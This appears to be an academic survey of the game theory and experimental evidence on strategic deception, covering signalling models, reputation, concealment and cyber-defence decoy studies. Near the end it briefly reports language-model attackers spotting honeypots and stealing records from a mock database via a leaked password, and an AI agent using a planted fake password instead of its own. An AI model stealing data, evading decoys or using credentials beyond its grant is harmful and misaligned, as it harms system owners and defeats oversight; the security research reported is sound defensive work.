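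These receivers had little reason to be suspicious, since they never saw the payoffs and nobody told them that the sender's interests differed from theirs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what senders expect than of how people respond to a known opponent. The receivers' trust was also reasonable on the whole, because 54% of the individual senders' messages were true. Sutter adds that the double bluff works only when there are two options. With three, a receiver who disbelieves the message still doesn't know which of the other two to choose.

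### Can a level-k model fit anything?

Critics worry that a researcher can choose the naive starting point and the share of people at each level after seeing the results, and so explain almost anything. Crawford himself asks how anyone could pick the right one from the "plethora" of possible models. The problem is worst when people have only two options, because any mixture of lies and truths fits some mixture of odd and even levels.

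One of Crawford's own examples shows how much depends on these choices. In an experiment by Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller, one person hid a prize in one of four boxes labelled A, B, A and A, and another opened one box to look for it. In equilibrium, both choose at random. But 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the third box, so seekers won more often than equilibrium predicts. A level-k model that starts from random choice would make the same prediction as equilibrium. Crawford and Nagore Iriberri therefore started from a naive player who prefers the box marked B and the two at the ends. They estimated that 19% of players were at level 1, 32% at level 2, 24% at level 3 and 25% at level 4, although Crawford says that higher levels are usually rarer.

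The eye-tracking data provide a check that depends less on fitting, because Wang and colleagues assigned senders to levels from their messages alone. A level-2 sender should look at the payoffs from the choices that level-0, level-1 and level-2 reasoning would produce, while a level-1 sender should look only at the payoffs from the first two. For five of the six senders at level 1 or 2, eye movements best fitted the level their messages suggested. This is encouraging, but six people is a very small sample.

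Crawford describes a betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues that offers another check. Two players kept 10 points each unless both agreed to bet against each other. There were three equally likely states.

| State | First player's points from betting | Second player's points from betting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 5 |

The first player knew only whether the state was C, and the second knew only whether it was A. The reasoning goes in three steps:

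1. The second player should refuse to bet in A, where he would get nothing.
2. If the first player realizes this, she should refuse whenever the state isn't C, because the bet could then go ahead only in B, where she gets 5.
3. If the second player realizes that, he should always refuse, because she will bet only in C, where he gets 5.

Perfect reasoners therefore never bet with each other, but about half of the subjects were willing to. Brocas and colleagues sorted the subjects into four groups by their behavior. Three groups matched players who take one, two or three of these steps, and the fourth matched none of these. The players who took only the first step doubted too little. They understood their own payoffs but didn't consider what they could learn from the other player's willingness to bet.

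The main reply to the critics is that level-k models predict well. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), a survey, concludes that these and closely related models "often out-predict equilibrium" when people first face a game. That is an advantage over a model that only fits old data, but it doesn't prove that people reason in levels. The survey covers many kinds of games, and Crawford says that evidence on the truthful starting point, which matters most for deception, is limited. *Non-equilibrium behavior in games* (2018) also finds signs that people rule out bad strategies step by step, without a naive starting point.

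The models' success is also mostly limited to unfamiliar situations. Crawford notes that equilibrium often predicts well once players have learned from similar games, citing a study of professional tennis at Wimbledon. Wang and colleagues found that play moved slightly toward equilibrium over their 45 rounds, as messages became less informative when interests conflicted. But when the same two students played together for the whole experiment, senders were more truthful than among strangers, even with a bias of 2.

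## How does repeated play change what deception can earn?

When the same agents meet repeatedly, a receiver can check past messages against what happened, then stop believing a sender who lied or reward an honest one by acting on its next message. Both responses make lying less profitable. But repetition also lets a deceiver build trust with true statements before telling a lie that matters, and deception can then earn more than it would in a single meeting.

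### Honest until the stakes are high

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied receivers who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives they don't know. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy can build a reputation by behaving like a friend for a while, then exploit it by deceiving the receiver.

In an example with invented numbers, an intelligence agency receives two reports from an informant, each about a separate question whose answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After each report, the agency picks a number from 0 to 1 and then learns the answer. It loses the squared distance between its number and the answer, multiplied by a stake of 1 in the first round and 5 in the second. The informant is either loyal and always tells the truth, or an enemy who gains whatever the agency loses. The agency initially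 thinks the informant is loyal with probability 0.9.

An enemy informant has no reason to be honest in the last round. The agency knows this, so it gives the second report a 0.9 chance of being true and picks a number 0.1 away from the reported answer. If the report is a lie, the agency is wrong by 0.9 and loses 5 × 0.81 = 4.05. An agency that had caught the informant lying in the first round would ignore the second report and pick 0.5, losing only 5 × 0.25 = 1.25.

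| Enemy's plan | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth, then lie | 0 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Lie at once | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Tell the truth twice | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Send no reports | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The enemy therefore tells the truth in the first round and lies in the second, when the stake is high. Its deception earns it 4.00 more than lone honesty, 4.05 more than shared honesty and 2.55 more than silence. If both stakes were 1, it would lie in the first round, because the second would be worth too little to wait for.

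The agency knows all of this but still does better by listening. Nine in ten informants are loyal, so it loses 0.45 on average, compared with 1.50 if it ignored every report.

If the agency starts with only a 50% belief in the informant's loyalty, an enemy can't always wait until a later round to lie. An enemy who always told the truth in the first round would gain no reputation from it, since the agency would expect true reports from friends and enemies alike. In equilibrium, the enemy lies in the first round about 37% of the time, so a true first report raises the agency's belief in the informant's loyalty from 50% to 61%. Sobel describes this as deceiving by telling the truth, because an enemy's accurate report misleads the agency about the informant's loyalty more than a lie would have.

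The timing problem also arises with other secret advantages. Axelrod (*The rational timing of surprise*, 1979) considers leaders who have a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon. Using such a resource risks revealing it, so they must decide whether to use it now or save it for an event that may matter more.

### When the sender is certainly an enemy

The enemy profits in this example only because the agency thinks it might be loyal. Talk between known enemies is worthless however often they meet, so a known enemy would get 1.50, the same as if it sent nothing.

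With two rounds, an enemy informant gains nothing over silence unless the agency initially puts the chance that the informant is loyal above 1/4. Each extra round halves this threshold, whatever the stakes, because the enemy has one more chance to improve its reputation. With ten rounds, a one in a thousand chance of loyalty is enough for an enemy to gain something.

Deception can pay when an opponent misreads the past, even if that opponent doesn't hope to be dealing with a friend. Sobel discusses an example by David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel in which two players meet twice in a zero-sum game, so the column player loses whatever the row player gains. The row player's payoffs are as follows:

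| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 7 |

Half the row players choose Up every time. The others are strategic and choose Up in the first round and Down in the second. The column player knows that strategic players choose Up half the time, but doesn't know that they always do so in the first round. After seeing Up, he thinks there is a 2/3 chance that he faces a player who always chooses Up, when the chance is really 1/2. He moves to Right to protect himself against another Up, and the strategic player chooses Down and earns 7. Her total over the two rounds is 12, whereas she would average about 7.8 if both players reasoned perfectly.

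If the column player makes no such mistake, a known enemy can't gain by building trust, but it may still gain by hiding what it knows. In a model by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a spy may have a secret source inside a target's organisation. The target knows the spy is an adversary but isn't sure the source exists. The spy leaves the source's information unused for a while to seem ignorant, and the target then acts more openly.

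### A secret that loses its value when used

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the basic theory of such concealment in the 1960s. Renault (2018) presents a standard example in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. The game starts in one of two equally likely states and stays there, and only the row player learns which it is. In every round, the row player chooses Top or Bottom while the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player earns 1 at Top-Left in state one or Bottom-Right in state two, and nothing otherwise. The column player loses whatever the row player earns. Both see each other's choices, but neither is told the payoffs.

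The game can be pictured as one between a thief and a guard at two warehouses. All the valuables are in warehouse A (state one) or warehouse B (state two), and only the thief knows which. The thief plays Top to visit A or Bottom to visit B, while the guard plays Left to stand at B or Right to stand at A. The thief earns 1 by visiting the full warehouse while the guard is at the other one.

If the thief goes straight to the full warehouse, he earns 1/2 on average in the first round, because the guard doesn't yet know where to stand. But the guard learns from the visit where the valuables are and stands there from then on, so the thief earns nothing in later rounds.

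The thief can instead ignore what he knows and toss a coin before every visit. He then goes to the full warehouse half the time and finds it unguarded half of those times, so he earns 1/4 a round on average, however long the game lasts. If he knows which round will be the last, he can do a little better by using his information only in that round.

| Number of rounds | Use the information at once | Never use it | Use it only in the last round |
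|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 25.00 | 25.25 |

The guard may know that the thief has a secret and is tossing a fair coin to protect it. He still can't tell which warehouse to guard, so the thief benefits from concealment even when the guard fully expects it. This isn't deception in Sobel's sense, though, because the guard learns nothing from the thief's choice of warehouse, and so neither choice leaves him with worse beliefs than the other.

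The guard still has to watch the thief. If he chose his position at random every round, regardless of what he saw, the thief could visit the full warehouse every time and earn 1/2 a round. The thief hides which warehouse is full only because a watchful guard would use that information against him.

In a long game, no plan gets the thief much more than hiding what he knows, which gets him an average of 1/4 per round. When his choices depend on what he knows, they tend to change the guard's beliefs, and beliefs that follow Bayes' rule can't keep changing by large amounts forever. Over 100 rounds, he can average at most 0.1 more than he gets by hiding, and the limit on this gain shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

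Patience matters too. If the thief values each round at δ times the one before, using the information at once is worth 1/2 in total, and never using it is worth (1/4)/(1 − δ). Never using it is better than using it at once only if δ is above 1/2.

### How much to give away

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all games of this type, including those in which the informed player should reveal something. Let p be the probability the uninformed player assigns to state one, and let u(p) be what the informed player could earn per round if it knew no more than its opponent. In the warehouse game, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p is 1/2.

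Under the theorem, the informed player's best long-run average payoff is the concavification of u, which is the curve a string would make if stretched tightly over the graph of u. Where u dips, the string runs straight across above it.

The informed player can release one clue at the start, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the state, and reveal nothing more. The clue moves the opponent's belief from p to one of several new beliefs, which must average to p, and the informed player earns u at the new belief from then on. Where the string is straight, its height at p is the average payoff from the best such clue.

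In the warehouse game, the graph of u is a single hump, so the string lies along it and no clue helps the thief. For example, a clue that moved the guard's belief from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4 would reduce the thief's earnings from 1/4 to 3/16 a round.

Renault gives another example in which both full concealment and full openness earn nothing. The states are again equally likely, and the table shows the row player's payoffs.

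| State and choice | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State one, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State one, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State two, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State two, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the row player reveals the state, the column player chooses Middle in state one and Left in state two, and loses nothing. If the row player reveals nothing, the column player chooses Right, where gains and losses average zero.

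The row player's best plan is to mislead the column player some of the time. In state one, it picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4. In state two, it reverses these odds. It then repeats its first choice forever. After seeing Top, the column player gives state one a probability of 3/4. He would then lose an average of 3 a round by playing Left, or 1 by playing Middle or Right. After Bottom, the losses for Left and Middle are swapped, so the row player earns an average of 1 a round in either case.

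One time in four, the row player's first choice points to the wrong state. In state one, the column player assigns the true state a probability of only 1/4 after seeing Bottom, but would have assigned it 3/4 after seeing Top. This is deception under Sobel's definition. The column player knows exactly how often it happens, yet it still earns the row player 1 more per round than either openness or full concealment.

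Later work has tested whether the theorem holds in other settings. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, extend part of it to any payoff that depends only on the long run, meaning that changing a finite number of rounds doesn't affect it. The informed player can still guarantee the height of the string, and needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But the opponent may have no single strategy that holds every informed player to that amount. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces the lasting opponent with a series of newcomers. The theorem still holds if the newcomers see all past actions accurately, but the informed player can sometimes earn more if they see them imperfectly.

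### When patience supports honesty

Outside zero-sum games, both sides can gain from honest talk, and repeated play gives them a way to protect it. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them a higher payoff than the others could limit it to. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, describe the obvious way to apply this to honesty, which they name after the saying "Fool me once, shame on you." The receiver believes the sender until it discovers a lie, then ignores the sender forever.

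Suppose that a consultant with the same preferences as Sally, the job applicant, reports on a new project each month, and the firm later learns the truth. She wants the firm's response to be higher than the truth by b. If she is honest and the firm believes her, she loses b² a month, so one successful lie can gain her at most b². If the firm then stops listening, she loses an extra 1/12 every month. When she values each month at δ times the one before, honesty is her best choice if

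b² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1/12

With b = 1/20, she needs a δ of only 0.03 for complete honesty. With b = 1/4, where babbling is the only equilibrium in a single meeting, a δ of 0.43 is enough. In a completely honest equilibrium, she gives up the gain from a lie because being believed next month is worth more to her.

This works because Sally wants the response to follow the truth, even if a little above it. Some other senders lose nothing when receivers ignore them. Suppose a fundraiser reports how much a project deserves, from 0 to 100. The donor wants to give exactly that amount, and the fundraiser earns a fixed share of the gift. If all amounts are equally likely, gifts average 50 when she is honest and the donor believes her. If he stops listening, he gives 50 every time. She therefore loses nothing when he stops trusting her, and she keeps whatever she gained by exaggerating. Wilson and Vespa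 (2019), in *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, prove that the threat of babbling can't sustain full honesty from senders like this, however patient they are. The result also holds if the fundraiser dislikes risk, since she would then prefer the steady 50.

Wilson and Vespa also tested a version with milder incentives, in which babbling hurts the sender, but too little to deter lying. A project was good or bad with equal probability, and the receiver could invest fully, partly or not at all. Whatever the project's quality, the sender got 1 for full investment, 1/3 for partial investment and 0 for none. Each round counted three quarters as much as the one before. If the sender reported honestly and the receiver served only its own interests, investing fully in good projects and not at all in bad ones, the sender averaged 1/2 per round. Under babbling,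 the receiver invested partly every time, which gave the sender 1/3.

A lie about a bad project thus gained the sender 1 at once and reduced its payoff by 1/6 in each later round, or 1/2 in total, so the sender did better by lying. But suppose the receiver rewarded honesty by investing partly in projects that the sender admitted were bad. A lie would then gain the sender only 2/3 and reduce its payoff by 1/3 in each later round, or 1 in total, so the sender would do better to be honest. Economists call this reward an information rent, which the sender receives because it could lie, although it never does.

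In the experiment reported in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2020), most pairs failed to find this arrangement. In the last eight of the repeated games, senders admitted that a project was bad only 26% of the time. When pairs could chat before playing, that figure rose to 80%, and receivers invested fully in 86% of good projects instead of 28%. About three quarters of the chats mentioned the plan with the reward, but very few of those mentioned any punishment for breaking it. Wilson and Vespa conclude that people had trouble agreeing on how to divide the gains from honesty, which suggests that patience alone is a weak safeguard against deception when partners can't discuss that division.

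Kivinen and Kuzmics also object that carrying out the threat of babbling would hurt the receiver as well as the sender. After a lie, both would rather make up and start again than have the receiver ignore the sender forever, so a sender who expects forgiveness has little reason to fear the threat. Parents who threaten never to believe a child again face this problem.

Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for equilibria in which the two sides would never both prefer to abandon a punishment. They prove that the receiver can't get close to its best payoff in any of them. One way to reach the best result still available is for the sender to tell the truth and the receiver to respond with a compromise between their wishes. Their main example is a minister who depends on a permanent official for information. To get honest advice, the minister sometimes has to give the official part of what the official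 wants. In the Crawford and Sobel setting, the more biased the official is, the worse the minister does.

### Lies that nobody can check

All these arrangements rely on lies eventually coming to light, but many lies stay hidden for a long time or are never discovered. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a receiver who never learns the true state and a sender who never sees what the receiver does. Although the receiver can't identify any single lie, it can count how often the sender sends each message.

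Suppose a financial adviser is in the car seller's position. One fund in three is good, she wants her client to buy every fund, and he buys a fund if he thinks it is at least as likely to be good as bad. In a single meeting he would ignore her. In a long relationship he can set a quota of 200 recommendations for every 300 funds and treat any recommendation beyond that as a warning. She can then do no better than recommend all 100 good funds and 100 of the bad ones. The client buys two thirds of the funds, and she earns 2/3, compared with 1/3 if she were honest and he believed her. The quota replaces the large penalty that held the car seller to her rate of lying.

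This control is fragile. The quota limits how many funds the adviser recommends but not which ones. If she earned slightly more from bad funds, she would fill it with the 200 bad ones, and her recommendations would be worse than useless. Jain's solution concept also allows small departures from each side's best choice, so the client can stick to his quota at the end of a batch even when he would do better to drop it. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos studied a similar relationship under a stricter standard of rationality and found that repetition didn't benefit a sender like this adviser, whose preferences don't depend on the state.

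### Doubts about the sender's conscience

*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) shows that whether a public record of past lies makes lying unprofitable depends on what receivers know about the sender. In this version of the car lot example, each buyer comes only once and can see what the seller said about every earlier car and what condition it was in. A sale is worth 1 to the seller, and a lie reduces her payoff by c because it troubles her conscience.

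If buyers know c, and c is less than 1, she can never average more than the 1/3 she would earn by always being honest. She would like to call half of the faulty cars sound, as before, but buyers can't see whether she is keeping to that rate. To stop her from lying every time, they have to refuse to buy for a while after some of her lies, and the lost sales cancel the gain.

If buyers don't know c, she can do better by seeming more scrupulous than she is. Let C be the highest lying cost that buyers think possible, and p the share of sound cars. Pei proves that the most a very patient seller can earn is

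p × [1 + (C − c) / (2p + C(1 − 2p))]

The table gives this figure for a seller with no conscience at all (c = 0) when one car in three is sound.

| Highest lying cost that buyers think possible | Most she can earn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Almost 1 | 0.67 |

In the last row she earns as much as if she could commit to the best rate of lying. The limit doesn't depend on how likely buyers think the most scrupulous type is, as long as they consider it possible and she is patient enough. But a seller who really is the most scrupulous type gains nothing, because she has no more scrupulous type to imitate.

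In Pei's equilibrium, a seller can lie for profit, rebuild her reputation with a period of honesty, and then exploit it again. Each lie gives buyers evidence against her, but it doesn't prove that she has no conscience, because even the most scrupulous seller sometimes lies. In Sobel's model, an enemy can't recover this way, because friends never lie and so one lie is enough to identify him.

For the same reason, a seller with no conscience can be worse off if buyers think that some sellers have a very strong one. Suppose that some sellers would lose more than 1 by lying, so lying is never worth it for them, and that a few of these would lose much more than the rest. Moderately scrupulous sellers can then benefit from imitating the strictest. They tell fewer lies as a result, which makes it easier for buyers to tell when a lie came from a seller with no conscience.

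A fuller public record doesn't always help the sender either. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a patient player who announces what it will do and then keeps or breaks its word. Each kept promise makes the player seem more likely to be honest. When others can see only a limited number of its past actions and announcements, along with whether it kept its word, this reputation can earn it as much as a binding commitment would. When they can see its entire history, there is an equilibrium in which it earns less.

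## Do people who have been told to expect deception still lose to it?

Sobel's theory of credibility predicts that some enemies, meaning senders whose interests oppose the receiver's, will tell the truth while little is at stake and lie when more is. In equilibrium, receivers allow for this, so an enemy who waits to lie earns no more on average than one who lies early. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) tested this prediction on students in Paris in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*. Senders who waited to lie did better than those who lied early, even though the receivers had been told beforehand how often human senders lied.

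### A round worth five others

A sender and a receiver played 20 rounds. In each round the sender saw a number, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and sent a message claiming it was 0 or 1. The receiver picked any number from 0 to 1 and then learned the true number. The sender earned 100 times the receiver's squared error, and the receiver earned 100 points minus that amount, so their interests were exactly opposed. Round five counted five times as much as any other.

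In the main version, a fifth of the senders were machines that always told the truth. The receivers knew this and that human senders lied in half their messages on average. The software set that average by giving each human sender between 9 and 11 lies to use. The instructions didn't say how human senders earned their points. Each group played the whole game five times, with new pairs each time.

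A receiver's best choice differs from the message by exactly the probability that the message is a lie, so the gap between the message and his actual choice measures how much he doubts the sender.

As in Sobel's model, enemies can't all wait to lie when honest senders are scarce. If every human sender told the truth for four rounds and then lied, a receiver would think the fifth message was 80% likely to be a lie, and the lie would earn only 500 × 0.2² = 20 points. A sender who lied in round one instead would earn 100, because the receiver would trust her completely. The receiver would then ignore her and pick 0.5 every time, which would earn her another 200 points over the next four rounds. In equilibrium, senders therefore spread their first lies over the first five rounds so that every plan in use earns the same, about 238 points by the end of round five. About 14% of human senders should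 wait until round five.

In the 500 plays of the main version, 28% of senders did. By the end of round five they had averaged 361 points, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier. Senders would have earned 225 if they could send no messages, and nothing if they were all honest and receivers believed them. Even those who lied earlier earned more than 225, partly because receivers who had caught a lie often tried to guess the number instead of picking 0.5.

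After four true messages, the sender was slightly more likely to be a human about to lie than a machine, so the receiver should have ignored the fifth message. Instead, receivers' average doubt, d, was only about 29%, almost the same as for the fourth message. A lie in round five earned 500 × (1 − 2d) points more than the truth, so the patient senders gained about 210 points by lying in that round.

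### Knowing how often people lie, but not when

Ettinger and Jehiel explain these results with the analogy-based sequential equilibrium, a theory they published in 2010. In this theory, some players group together many situations in which an opponent acts and know only the opponent's average behaviour across the group. Otherwise they reason well and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

A coarse receiver in this game knows that human senders lie half the time and assumes the chance of a lie is the same in every round. Each true message therefore halves the odds that the sender is human. The odds start at four to one, so after four true messages they are one to four, and he thinks the fifth message has only a 10% chance of being a lie. The table shows how much different receivers would doubt a sender who has not yet lied.

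| Receiver | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In equilibrium, where all reason perfectly | 39% | 31% | 20% | 8% | 35% |
| Coarse | 40% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 10% |
| Rational, where three quarters of players are coarse | 40% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 50% |

A lie in round five earns 405 points from a coarse receiver and 125 from a rational one. Coarse senders miss this opportunity because they don't see that their messages affect how receivers respond later, so they might as well toss a coin in each round. If a quarter of senders are rational, they all wait until round five to lie. One in 32 coarse senders produces the same pattern by luck, bringing the total share of senders who do this to 27%, close to the observed 28%.

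The receivers also seemed to fall into two groups. Among those who saw four true messages, 57% trusted the sender increasingly through round five, while 24% grew more trusting and then turned wary in round five. By the end of that round, the trusting group averaged 615 points and the wary group 695. A receiver who picked 0.5 every time would have been guaranteed 675. Most receivers in this position would therefore have done better to ignore the messages, even though they knew the true rate of lying.

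The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of rational players to match the share of senders who waited. They acknowledge that this gives their theory an extra degree of freedom, but argue that the same share also fits the receivers' behavior and several other versions of the game. When only a tenth of the senders were machines, for example, 25% of human senders waited, whereas equilibrium predicts 7.5%. The evidence is more mixed for sessions in which round five counted ten times as much as the others. Equilibrium predicts a rise from 14% to 18%, and the coarse-reasoning theory predicts no change. The share fell to 19%, which is about one percentage point from the level equilibrium predicts, although the change was in the opposite direction.

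Neither theory fits the results from the version of the game that ended after round five. Only 5% of human senders waited to lie, and receivers still doubted the fifth message by 38%. Senders seem to have been afraid to wait when the crucial round was also the last.

The instructions may also have encouraged coarse reasoning. A receiver told only that people lie half the time has no particular reason to think the rate varies from round to round. This weakens the experiment as evidence of how people reason unprompted, but many real warnings also describe how common a fraud is without indicating when it will happen. The quota of lies made little difference. When senders could lie as often as they liked, they lied in 46% of messages, and 28% of them waited until round five to lie.

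### Learning the motive, and learning from a loss

In four sessions, the experimenters read both sides' payoffs aloud, so receivers knew that human senders wanted them to be wrong. Knowing this hardly helped receivers at first. In the first two plays, senders who waited averaged 375 and 386 points, while other senders averaged 298 and 257. In the last three plays, waiting no longer earned significantly more than other plans. Across all five plays, 19% of senders waited.

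Meeting a patient liar seems to have changed receivers most. In the main version, 30% of receivers who had met one turned wary in round five of the last two plays, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. Receivers met such senders by chance, so the difference probably comes from the experience itself. When receivers also knew the senders' payoffs, the corresponding figures over all plays were 57% and 16%. Knowing why a sender might lie apparently helped people understand what had happened to them, even though it didn't protect them the first time.

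Receivers therefore learn, but fraudsters can keep finding new victims who know the general statistics on fraud but have never seen the trick.

### Lies that a partner cannot prove

In the Paris game, receivers found out about every lie at once. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) let senders choose how easily a lie could be discovered. A manager privately saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and reported a number of stars to an investor. The investor then kept 100 tokens or invested them, and both players saw one of the three cards, drawn at random. If the investor had invested, he received 300 tokens for a star and 30 for a blank card. The manager earned 230 if the investor invested and 30 if not, whatever the card showed. Both players knew these payoffs, so investors had good reason to expect exaggeration.

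A manager who falsely claims three stars is caught if a blank card turns up. A false claim of two stars is always deniable, because either kind of card is consistent with it. Groups played 27 rounds, either with a new partner each time or with the same partner throughout. The table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each kind of lie when their cards allowed it.

| Lie | Chance of exposure | New partner each round | Same partner throughout |
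|---|---|---|---|
| Claims three stars, has none | 100% | 28% | 1% |
| Claims three stars, has one | 67% | 31% | 3% |
| Claims three stars, has two | 33% | 42% | 17% |
| Claims too many stars, but fewer than three | 0% | 52% | 47% |

Managers with a lasting partner had reason to avoid being caught, because their investors invested in only 16% of the rounds after catching a lie, compared with 63% after a blank card that exposed nothing. Reputation cut false claims from 50% of all announcements to 31%, but it had no significant effect on deniable lies. Among managers who lied, 47% told only deniable lies when they had the same partner throughout, compared with 9% when partners changed. With a lasting partner, those who told only deniable lies earned more than the others.

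Investors earned about the same in both versions. The next table compares what each side earned with a lasting partner to what it would have earned under honesty or silence. The managers' figures are calculated from investment rates because some of the averages in the paper exceed 230 tokens, the most a manager could earn.

| Tokens per round, same partner throughout | As played | All announcements true | No announcements |
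|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 145 | about 133 | about 145 |
| Investor | 154.5 | 164.5 | 137.4 |

Managers as a group therefore earned about 12 tokens more than if all had been honest, and about the same as if all had stayed silent. A single manager still had a strong reason to lie. When partners changed every round, managers averaged 150 tokens, but one who was always honest would have averaged about 107, because investors would still have discounted his claims.

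Investors did better with dishonest announcements than with none, because they could believe a manager who admitted to having no stars or only one. But an investor who ignored the announcements and always invested would have averaged 165 tokens, as much as investors earned when announcements were true. Tergiman and Villeval chose the payoffs so that only very cautious people should refuse to invest, which limits the harm lies could do. In a market full of bad investments, the same lies would probably hurt investors much more.

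### Warning professional intruders about decoys

Students in a laboratory may be easier to fool than people who deal with deception for a living. Some of the best evidence on professionals comes from network security. Defenders place honeypots and other decoys among real machines, and any contact with a decoy sets off an alarm.

*The Tularosa study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment with more than 130 professional testers, whose usual work is to attack networks to find their weaknesses. Each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real machines. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which looked real in a first scan but could not be successfully attacked. Some testers' instructions included the line "There may be deception on the network," but some of those testers had no decoys in their copy.

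Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 testers.

| Average per tester, unless stated | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, false warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
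| Alerts from real machines for the commonest attack | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Decoys targeted with the main attack tool | – | – | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Minutes before first touching a decoy | – | – | 21 | 12 |
| Testers who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

Decoys slowed the testers down. Part of this effect comes from doubling the number of machines to search, which decoys also do in practice. The warning didn't help testers avoid the decoys. Those who read it touched one sooner, apparently because they went looking for the deception. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

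Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may be more effective when attackers know about them, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that decoys work at all. Warned testers targeted more decoys and attempted fewer logins. The researchers count both as successes for the deception, the second because it suggests that warned testers made less progress. But fewer logins could equally mean that the warning helped testers by making them more careful. The paper also compares many measures and, for lack of space, leaves out pairwise comparisons that weren't significant, so a few of the reported differences may be due to chance.

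The false warning had no statistically significant effect, although some testers blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there. An earlier pilot study had suggested a stronger effect. In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) describes how one team of three experts attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart:

- The first time, they didn't know about the decoys. They aimed 83% of their attacks at them, although decoys made up only 19% of the machines.
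- The second time, they knew that there were decoys but still couldn't pick them out. They became more cautious and avoided an old version of Windows, on real machines and decoys alike.
- The third time, they were expecting decoys, but the network had none. They spent a long time looking for them, confidently labelled some real machines as fakes, and never realized the truth.
- The fourth time, they had the decoy system's user guide. They managed to avoid setting off alarms, but had to use slower and older methods.

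A working network has many ordinary faults that a suspicious intruder can mistake for tricks. The simulated network had few, which could explain why the false warning had less effect in the larger experiment. The pilot is only suggestive, though, because the same three people took part each time and there was no comparison group.

### General warnings and specific ones

The user guide helped the three experts more than the bare news that decoys existed, and more recent work also suggests that specific knowledge helps attackers. In *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), AI attackers correctly identified 97% of decoys when they knew the specific signs that give decoys away, compared with 19% when they didn't. In simulations in *Perry* (2025), an attacker who already knew the network could bypass the decoys, and the value of a given arrangement of decoys varied a lot between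 attackers and networks.

The Tularosa testers were told that there might be deception somewhere, and the Paris participants were told the overall rate of lying. Neither group was told which machine or message to doubt, so they could respond only by doubting more overall, which leads to mistakes about honest things too. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) assumes that the Tularosa warning made testers more sceptical and less willing to engage. This fits the fall in attempted logins, but not the rise in the number of decoys they targeted.

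How much a deception gains also depends on what else the defender could do. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had a small language model try to steal records from a mock database that leaked a working password, and it succeeded in all 20 sessions. It failed in all 20 when Ghifiardi closed the leak, and in all 20 when he instead replaced the leaked password with a fake one that raised an alarm. The alarm cut the model off in 19 of the sessions with the fake password.

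Simply closing the leak stopped every theft, so the fake password could not stop any more, though it looks perfect when compared with no defence. The fake password's advantage was that it revealed the intruder, but it also risked locking out legitimate users. In a separate trial, an AI agent with legitimate access and its own valid password used the fake one instead, and the system locked it out.

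### When only one side can deceive

The people being deceived in these experiments had few ways to deceive in return. The Paris receivers couldn't send messages, and the investors could only invest or refuse. The Tularosa testers could attack quietly, but no live defender was watching, so they had nobody to mislead. The experiments therefore show how much a deceiver can take from someone whose main defence is doubt, but not whether deception pays when both sides practise it.

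If people took turns in the two roles, lying would gain them almost nothing over shared honesty, according to a rough calculation from the payoffs. In the Paris game, each pair always shared 900 points over the first five rounds, so players who alternated would average 450 however much they lied. In the investment game with lasting partners, players who alternated equally would average about 150 tokens a round as people actually played, 149 if all announcements were true, and 141 with no announcements. Each manager would still have a reason to lie.

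This assumes that people would behave the same way if they changed roles, which none of these experiments tested. Someone who has just planned a lie for round five might find it easier to expect one. In the Paris experiment, many receivers learned to expect a lie only after a loss, and they might have learned sooner if they had played as senders first.

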